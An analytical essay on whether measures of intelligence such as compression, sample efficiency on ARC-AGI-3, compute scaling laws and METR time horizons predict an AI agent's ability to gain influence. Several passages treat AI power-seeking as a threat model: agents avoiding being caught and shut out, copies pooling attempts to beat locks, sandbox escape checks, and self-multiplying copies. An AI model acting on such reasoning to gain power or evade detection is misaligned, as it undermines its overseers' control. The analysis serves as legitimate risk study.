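In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character on about 100 million characters each of web pages, code and mathematics papers. They used the newest texts they could find, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of −0.93 between average bits per character and average benchmark score (−1 would be a perfect straight line). A model's average score was typically about 3 percentage points from the fitted line.

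The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, such as when the researchers compared compression of web pages with mathematics scores. They left three models out of the mathematics comparison because their training data apparently included benchmark questions.

The relationship between compression and coding skill may not be linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer coding models on a wider range of programming tasks and found that a straight line fits the logarithm of the score better than the score itself, with a correlation of −0.956. This means each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. A small improvement in compression could then mean a large improvement in skill for a model that is already good.

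Neither study penalized the models for their size or the computation they used. The results are evidence that accurate prediction correlates with raw capability, but they don't show that an agent gains anything from having a short program. The correlations also don't show that compression causes the higher scores, since larger training runs tend to improve both.

*CompressARC* is better evidence of a causal link because it learns by compression alone. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built it to solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, must work out the rule that links them, and applies it to a new grid. The system starts each puzzle with a random network of only 76,000 parameters. It then searches for a short description of the known grids, where length is the number of bits needed to specify the network's input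 plus the number needed to correct its output. The output for the missing grid doesn't add to this count. The hope is that the shortest description of the known grids will also produce the missing one correctly.

After about 20 minutes per puzzle, the system solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A conventional network that learned only from the same puzzle's examples solved 0.75%. This is impressive for a system with no earlier training, although one based on a large language model had already scored 87.5% on the benchmark in 2024. Liao and Gu also built in the fact that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours doesn't change the rule, and they used the training puzzles to improve the design, so some of the knowledge was in the architecture before compression began.

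### Scoring a whole system in bits

Many AI systems now use tools, search for documents and check their own work, so the compression score of the model alone leaves out much of what they can do. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, propose scoring the whole system by the number of extra bits it needs to reconstruct a target, not counting anything it can work out or look up with its tools.

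Small experiments tested this. On 100 questions, giving a model the relevant documents cut the average number of bits needed to encode the correct answer from 24.46 to 6.17, while irrelevant documents cut it only to 21.52. Another experiment had the system describe short stories well enough to recreate their meaning. Letting it try 64 summaries instead of one reduced the number of bits needed from 292.1 to 127.5, with most of the gain coming from the first eight tries. As with the other efficiency scores, the result depends on the compute budget.

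The score can show progress that a success rate would not show. If a tool raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, the system will still nearly always fail, but it needs 90 fewer bits of help.

How well compression predicts an agent's influence depends on what is being compressed. In Qin and Zhang's chess experiment, the model compressed the moves that people had played in 100 recorded games. Giving it a list of legal moves reduced the encoding length from 9.83 bits per move to 6.55. Encoding length here measures how well the system imitates those players, so a system that predicted better moves than they made would score worse but probably win more games.

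The paper's protein experiment is closer to a test of control, because the system could produce any protein sequence that passed a set of checks and didn't have to copy a particular one. Feedback about failed checks raised its success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average code length from 403 bits to 28. The paper's coding rules assign about 6 bits to a success, so nearly all of the reduction comes from having fewer failures, which the success rate already showed.

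### How much does a better model help an agent act?

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, shows when accurate prediction is enough for good action. Take a Markov decision process with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate γ. The agent knows the rewards but has only an approximate model of how its actions change the state. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most ε. Then for any policy, the model's estimate of its value is wrong by at most

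γε / (1 − γ)²

At each step, the model can put at most ε of the probability in the wrong place. This changes the expected value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because the largest value any state can have is 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted errors over all later steps gives the bound.

With unlimited compute for planning, the agent can find the policy that looks best in its model. That policy is worse than the best one by at most twice the bound, because the model's value estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.18 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it could lose almost 20 out of 100. With γ = 0.999, twice the bound is more than the greatest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and real agents may do much better, but they suggest that long plans, which gaining influence often requires,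 need much more accurate models than short ones.

Pinsker's inequality, another standard result, connects ε to compression. If encoding with the model's predictions takes d more bits per step than encoding with the true probabilities, then ε is at most about 0.59√d. Guaranteeing an ε of at most 0.001 this way requires an excess below about three millionths of a bit per step. A sufficiently good compressor with unlimited computation for planning will therefore act almost optimally.

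The weak point is the phrase "for every state and action", because a code length is an average over only the data an agent has. Suppose the courier robot from earlier has always stayed at its depot. Its model might predict this history perfectly while wrongly implying that the road leads nowhere. The robot would then stay put even when the trip to the shop is worth more. Compressing the same records further would never correct the mistake, because the robot needs to try the road.

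The lemma holds for any rewards in the allowed range, so a better model is as useful to an agent that wants to shut itself down as to one that wants to govern a country. Better prediction can therefore make an agent more able to gain power without giving it any tendency to seek power.

### What a bit of information can buy

Besides a model of how the world works, an agent needs to know what state the world is in now. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what this knowledge can do. They measure uncertainty by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a system's state under the best code, and treat control as reducing it. If X is the system's initial state and C is the controller's action, then

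ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves when it can observe the system. ΔH_open is the most it could achieve without observing it. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action carries about the initial state. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and an operator can either flip it or leave it alone. Whatever a blind operator does, the switch will still be on half the time. An operator who can see the switch has one bit of information and can make sure it ends up off, removing one bit of entropy. If the operator's sensor is right only 90% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits. The operator can then get the switch off 90% of the time, which reduces its entropy by the same amount.

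If we give the blind operator a reset button that turns the switch off whatever its state, the operator can remove the whole bit of uncertainty without knowing the switch's state. A powerful enough action can therefore replace information. ΔH_open depends on the actions available, so an agent can get a lot of control from its position and very little from its intelligence.

Information matters most when acting without it does harm. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow quickly. If they double at every step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd derived a limit of this kind for the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic behaviour.

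The theorem sets an upper limit, and a controller that wastes its information can fall far short of it. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, because an operator who reliably turns the switch on when it should be off removes just as much uncertainty as one who reliably turns it off. Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). This brings the analysis closer to describing agents with goals.

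Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, says a controller uses information optimally if each bit it gathers reduces entropy by one extra bit. The switch operator meets this standard even with the unreliable sensor, but controls only a switch.

### Good predictors that can't steer

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but they can't change when one happens. The Solomonoff predictor, an ideal predictor that mixes the forecasts of all computable ones and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, would also be unable to change what it predicts. On any sequence, its code is longer than that of any given computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. But it only outputs probabilities, and Hutter had to add actions, rewards and planning to get AIXI. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, an agent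 with only one possible action has I(X; C) = 0, because its action is the same whatever it knows. A forecaster can influence events if readers act on its forecasts, because publishing a forecast is then an action.

An agent may also lack the facts it needs to make use of its available actions. Suppose two assistants compress an office's records, which happen to include the combination of a safe with 1,024 possible settings. One assistant saves 10 bits by noticing that the combination is the manager's birthday. The other misses this but saves 10 bits by noticing how a clerk misspells certain words. Their compressed files are the same length, but only the first assistant can open the safe. Ten bits is about one part in 89 million of Orav and Knoll's Wikipedia archive, far too little to show up in a comparison of compressors.

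Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that compression is the "shadow" of understanding and is distinct from it. Someone with a good model of how things are connected can predict them and so store them in less space, but there are other ways to save space. The astronomer Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but this would not have improved anyone's understanding of the planets.

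This objection is weaker when the difference in compression is large. A model that needs half as many bits as another to encode a wide range of data will probably know more of the facts that matter, and Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Code length seems more useful for rough comparisons between very different agents than for predicting which of two similar agents would win a conflict.

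Even an agent with a perfect model may not have enough computing power to plan with it, a limit the simulation lemma ignores. For example, an electronic lock might scramble whatever someone types and open only if the result matches a published 128-bit number. An agent that knows the scrambling rule can predict exactly how the lock will respond to any input. But if the rule is well designed, the agent can't work backwards from the published number and has to keep trying inputs. At a billion billion tries per second, this would take about ten trillion years.

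Chess shows how much planning can matter when the models are equally good. Any working chess program can predict exactly what the board will look like after any legal move, so they all score perfectly on this measure, but some lose to beginners and others beat the world champion.

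## Does learning from less experience make an agent more able to gain influence?

Unlike a chess program, which is given the rules, an agent in an unfamiliar situation has to discover them. A diplomat in a new country, for example, learns whom to trust partly by trusting people, and loses time and goodwill with each mistake. An agent that needs few such attempts to learn is sample-efficient, and one well-known definition of intelligence centers on this efficiency.

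François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, proposed it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like by programming in knowledge or supplying more training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. For one task and one course of training, his formula comes to

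score = ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

The system has to reach skill level θ, and ω is the value the tester places on skill at that task. GD is the generalisation difficulty, P is the system's priors (what it knew at the start), and E is its experience. The full formula averages this over the courses of training that get the system to θ, and then over a range of tasks.

Chollet defines GD, P and E using Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P is the fraction that the system's starting state already supplies. GD is the fraction still missing given both that starting state and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. It is near 0 if the test cases repeat the training cases and near 1 if the training cases reveal little about how to solve the test cases. E adds up the relevant information in each new piece of data, given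 what the system knows when the data arrives. Data that is irrelevant or already learned adds nothing, but a useful example that the system failed to learn from counts again the next time it appears.

Suppose two systems reach full skill (θ = 1) on a task with ω = 1 and GD = 0.5, and both start with P = 0.2. The first learns everything on first exposure, with E = 0.8, and scores 0.5. The second needs to see the same cases repeatedly, so its E is 2.3 and it scores 0.2.

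A chess engine whose programmers wrote in everything it needs has a GD of 0, so it scores 0 for chess however well it plays. This is reasonable if we want to credit the intelligence to the programmers, but the engine still wins its games. Where a skill came from matters for intelligence in Chollet's sense, but it hardly affects what an agent can do with that skill now. It matters more for what the agent could do later in a situation its programmers didn't foresee.

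### Counting moves

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, so he and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation built tests that approximate it. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest, a set of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or sometimes undo a move. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal.

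The designers tried to make prior knowledge as useless as possible. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basics such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on the number of actions the player takes. For each level the player completes, it is

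S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Later levels count for more, and an agent gets nothing for levels it doesn't finish. Thinking isn't an action, so an agent can reason for an hour before each move without losing a point.

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and took the median number of actions among those who finished the level. The baseline excludes people who got stuck, so a score of 100% is well above the average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

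### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% in early July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two setups used different harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while ARC Prize's provider adapter lets each model use the memory features its developer built for it.

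ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December, and the gap was still there. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with the adapter, became the first model to reach 100%.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness can also change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%, but on the ARC Prize results page, which lists one score per model, it scores 97.72% and ranks below GPT-6.2.

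### One system, several efficiencies

Astra is an unusually clear example of a system whose efficiency depends on how it is measured. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Measured by actions, it was about twice as efficient as the people ARC Prize tested.

Astra was far less cost-efficient than the human testers. Its run on the test's 55 semi-private games in that configuration cost $17,332, or about $315 a game. The testers earned $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed. Before bonuses, Astra cost about 25 times as much per game. The runs with the best scores cost even more, at $18,817 with the adapter and $26,098 with the standard harness. The comparison is rough because the testers' fee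 mostly paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Agents that use actions about equally efficiently can differ a lot in cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three systems that scored 100.0%, 99.9% and 99.0% on the public games at costs of $2,986, $654 and $400, respectively.

Using fewer actions doesn't always cost more money, though. In the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from none to maximum improved its score from 35.2% to 62.7% and cut the cost from $49,791 to $26,098. More reasoning per move probably saved money by reducing the number of moves.

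The ranking changes again if we count all the experience a system has ever had. Astra, like other large language models, learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the action count leaves this out. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes a small network he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. Measured by lifetime experience, this network is far more efficient than Astra, but it can only fill in coloured grids.

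To predict influence, I would use the action count rather than lifetime experience, because a rival facing Astra is affected by how many attempts Astra needs from now on, however much Astra read beforehand.

 

### What the harness changes

OpenAI's July post explains why a harness can make so much difference. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

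OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues. With these changes, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on the public games instead of 13.3% and produced a sixth as much output.

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

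Other harnesses change how the model learns. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99%. Part of that score came from having Fable also play any game on which Opus scored below 80, and counting the better score.

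A good harness can also help a modest system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices, not to any single one.

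These tests therefore measure the sample efficiency of a model together with its memory and tools. A low score is weak evidence that the model will learn slowly in use, because someone may later give it better memory without retraining it. Anyone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its official score in July would have underestimated it.

However, gains from a harness don't always carry over to new situations. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a reason to test models without specially designed help. Chollet has since accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, if testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is sensible for comparing models, but to forecast an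 agent's influence, it makes more sense to test the agent in the harness people will actually use.

### Do the games resemble a contest for influence?

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the benchmark's games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and that real-world tasks do too. But the games are deterministic, their goals are fixed, and nothing changes while the agent thinks. In a struggle for influence, rivals can act while the agent is thinking, and they change their plans when they see what it is doing.

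Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness, but The Next Web reports that it did no better than the model it replaced on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. Both scored 61. Astra improved at long projects involving knowledge work and got worse, by about as much, at a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Comparing two models can't settle much, and existing tests may reward knowledge more than quick learning. Still, if efficiency at unfamiliar games translated readily into general capability, we would expect Astra to have scored higher on the index than its predecessor.

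The games provide even less evidence about the tendency to seek power. ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in a sandbox and saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out. But the model's instructions in ARC-AGI-3 are to win the game, and breaking out would not obviously have helped it win.

### When there are few chances

Sample efficiency is most likely to help an agent gain influence when the agent gets only a few attempts. Suppose an agent earns nothing until it has learned a task, and 1 point per attempt after that. With 10 attempts, an agent that needs 3 to learn the task earns 7 points, and one that needs 30 earns nothing. With 10,000 attempts, they earn 9,997 and 9,970, a difference of about 0.3%.

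Some attempts can also leave the agent unable to try again. If each attempt carries a 5% chance that somebody catches the agent and shuts it out for good, an agent that needs 3 attempts has an 86% chance of getting through them, compared with 21% for an agent that needs 30. Bids for power often carry this risk, since people who fail to overthrow a government seldom get to try again.

A changing opponent has a similar effect. If a rival switches tactics every 20 rounds, an agent that needs 30 rounds to learn each tactic will never learn one before the rival switches, however many rounds they play. In a conflict with an unfamiliar opponent, an agent may face all of these problems at once.

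### Substitutes for direct experience

Some of the most skilled game-playing systems learned very inefficiently. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

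OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, trained on about 45,000 years of simulated play over ten months. A professional with 10,000 hours of practice has had little more than one year of play. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, so ranking the players by sample efficiency would have predicted the wrong winner.

These systems could rely on simulated practice because their simulators were exact. Nobody has an exact simulator of a parliament or a stock market, and practice in a poor one may teach an agent to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Even OpenAI Five had weaknesses that practice hadn't removed. When OpenAI opened it to the public, it won all but 42 of 7,257 games. It wasn't learning during those games, so a team that found a weakness could use it again.

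An agent can sometimes build its own simulator. In ARC Prize's sandbox test, Astra handled a maze game with guards by writing one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. After a few real moves, it could try many more in software. Astra achieved its sample efficiency here through simulation, which required extra computation.

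Copies of an agent can also share what they learn. This works when the same lesson applies to many cases and the early failures don't prompt anyone to change the defences. Suppose 10,000 doors each have a keypad that takes a four-digit code and locks for good after three wrong guesses, and there is one copy of the agent at each door. If all the doors have the same code, the copies at about a third of them can try every possible code between them, and the rest can then open their doors, provided nobody has changed the code. If every door has its own code, the copies will open only three on average.

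Agents with a lot of resources can usually make more attempts. A retailer with a thousand shops can test a risky new price in ten of them, while the owner of a single shop has to risk the whole business. The retailer can therefore drive an owner who learns from less experience out of business, even if it learns slowly itself. So learning from little experience helps an agent most while it still has few resources.

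## Does compute efficiency matter, or total compute?

A developer can make an AI system more capable by using more hardware or by getting more out of each calculation. Language models are useful for comparing the two because researchers have measured how a model's performance changes with the size of its training run. They call these relationships scaling laws.

### What ten times more compute buys

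In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. L is the loss, the average code length per token if the model were used to compress text, measured in nats (natural-log units) instead of bits. E is the loss an infinitely large model would still have with unlimited text. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data.

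Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a published figure, refitted the formula, and found that the original team's constants were slightly wrong.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 re-fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program averaged its errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The published paper also rounded the constants too heavily. The original constants imply that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-fit implies about 20. Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla 70B because its two other methods supported that ratio.

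At 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters need 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter per token, or 5.9 × 10²³ in all. With the re-fitted constants, the predicted loss is

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

With ten times the compute, a developer could increase the parameters and the tokens by a factor of √10 each, or about 3.16. The prediction becomes

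1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.921

The extra compute lowers the loss by 0.053. That is less than 3% of the total but about a third of the part that can be removed at all. Another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.035. (With the 2022 constants, the first increase would have looked better, at 0.067.)

The difference of 0.053 applies to every token, so over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the larger model gives the actual text about 10²³ times as much probability as the smaller one does. The formula doesn't measure how much more useful skill the larger model has.

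Work from 2026 makes the constants look less certain. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to two sets of training runs on Wikipedia text. The constant A was 239 in one set and 4.26 million in the other. In the second set, model size and data increased together, which makes it hard to tell which of them lowered the loss. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps only the best fit. This can hide quite different combinations that fit almost as well, a problem statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

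*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents may be fixed and that researchers should therefore concentrate on explaining the coefficients. If the exponents are fixed, a better training method would multiply the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. But in the Wikipedia paper, a fit to another dataset, Cosmopedia, gave an α of 0.47 and a β of 0.87, far from the re-fitted values for Chinchilla. Unstable fits could explain some of the difference.

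The formula also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason at length before they answer. By one 2025 estimate, the switch to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times more compute in the first stage, although these models cost much more to run.

### A lab with a hundred times the hardware

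Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, measured relative to a reference method. If a lab's algorithms reach a given loss with a tenth of the compute the reference method needs, their efficiency is 10.

Suppose a small lab has this efficiency but only a tenth of the compute that Chinchilla needed. A large lab uses the reference method and has a hundred times the small lab's hardware. The re-fitted scaling law then predicts the following losses, if we treat effective compute as if it were physical:

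| Lab | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.9 × 10²² | 10 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| Large | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 |
| Small, with the large lab's hardware | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 |

The large lab gets the better model even though it is ten times less efficient. The small lab would win with the same hardware, so its efficiency is a real advantage, but it would need an efficiency above 100 to win with the hardware it has. A score that divides performance by compute ranks the small lab first in either case.

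An advantage in efficiency may also be easier to lose than one in hardware. The large lab might be able to use the small lab's algorithms within months if it hires one of the small lab's engineers or reads its papers, but the small lab can't get a data centre that way.

### Efficiency gains that appear only at scale

The table assumes that an algorithm's efficiency doesn't change as the training run grows. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that efficiency had doubled about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Physical compute contributed even more, growing about ten-million-fold. The researchers warned that some improvements might depend on scale, because older designs can be more efficient than newer ones in small training runs.

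In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and undid the known improvements one at a time. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At this small scale, all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

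The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, which they take as the training budget of a notable model in 2023, and estimated the advantage there at 352 times. They attributed another factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla finding that developers should increase data as fast as model size. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360 times, still well below 22,000. Changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for 88% of this total, measured logarithmically.

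These numbers are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest network had only 29 million parameters. Over that range, a small error in a fitted exponent becomes a large error in the result. But if the general pattern is right, efficiency and total compute aren't independent. A developer with a small budget of 10¹⁶ calculations might have gained only a factor of 20 from all this algorithmic progress. That is less than the factor of 32 that ten years of Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance, would provide.

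Small developers may also have trouble finding the best algorithms. A method that looks ordinary or even bad in a small experiment might be excellent in a large one, which only developers with enough hardware can run.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. So a forecast of tenfold efficiency growth could come true even if efficiency relative to current models didn't rise.

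### Capability per parameter, per watt and per joule

Other measures concern the compute needed to run a model after training. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines capability density as ability per parameter relative to reference models, so a model with a density of 2 performs like a reference model twice its size. On reasoning benchmarks, density has doubled about every 3.5 months, or roughly elevenfold a year. At that pace, a 6.5-billion-parameter model a year from now would match today's 70-billion-parameter models.

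*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released from 2023 to 2026 and found that density has not risen for factual knowledge. Accuracy at a given model size rose by only a tenth of the roughly 15 percentage points a year that the densing law predicted, a trend statistically indistinguishable from zero. Recent small models therefore reason much better than old ones but recall few additional facts. An agent that has to work from memory would still benefit from being large, though one that can search the internet may not need to store more facts.

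In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide a model's accuracy by the power it draws. They ran over a million questions through models small enough for a personal computer or a workstation. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The share of questions on which the small models could stand in for a frontier model rose from 23.2% to 71.3%.

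Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold over the same period. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that answers in half the time at the same power uses half as many joules but the same number of watts. Both figures describe the same systems, and neither measures how many systems anyone can run. Data-centre chips got at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as personal-computer chips running identical models, so the owners with the most hardware also tend to have the most efficient hardware.

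Some proposals draw on the physics of computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* uses this principle to set lower limits on the power an intelligent system needs. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, suggests dividing the useful information a system gains by the energy it dissipates while learning. Information is useful here if it helps the system predict or control things that matter for its goals.

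Djordjevic separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the average chance of success across a range of environments. In his toy example, one agent learns a simple rule and another memorises every case. Both perform perfectly in training, but the rule learner is 50% more energy-efficient and has a capability of 1.00 in new environments, compared with 0.54 for the memoriser. Here the more efficient learner is also more capable, as Chollet's view of intelligence would suggest. But once both agents stop learning, they gain no further information, so their efficiency falls to zero while their capabilities stay the same. A fully trained agent could therefore gain a great deal of influence while scoring zero on efficiency.

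Djordjevic also discusses a proposal by Takahashi and Hayashi to measure empowerment per joule, where empowerment is how much information an agent's actions can carry about its later states. This measure is closer to power than accuracy is, but it still leaves out how many joules the agent has.

### What a time horizon leaves out

The evaluation organisation METR measures raw capability by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a person needs. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has each AI system try every task six times. It fits a curve to estimate the probability of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that probability is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task.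 The system usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR doesn't divide this score by compute, energy or money, so a system that spends $1,000 on a task gets the same credit as one that spends $1. It limits the number of tokens a model can use, but checks whether each model had enough.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found a doubling time of about seven months. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, estimates more recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. It attributes the faster pace to rising spending on reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown once that spending is a large share of the total. If so, some of the growth comes from having more compute. The time horizon doesn't separate this from efficiency gains, so it can help estimate what a system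 can do but not explain why. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. However, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

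Performance in ordinary work may be much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% success with data from inside two AI companies. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, unlike most attempts to gain influence. Models also did badly on METR's new tests of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by the models useful.

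### How efficiency could turn into numbers

The best argument that efficiency does predict influence is that halving the compute needed to run one copy of an AI system doubles the number of copies an owner can run with the same total compute. The owner could instead run each copy faster, or put copies on cheaper devices in more places. If the copies can do AI research, they may find ways to reduce the compute per copy further. A modest lead in efficiency could then grow into a large lead in influence.

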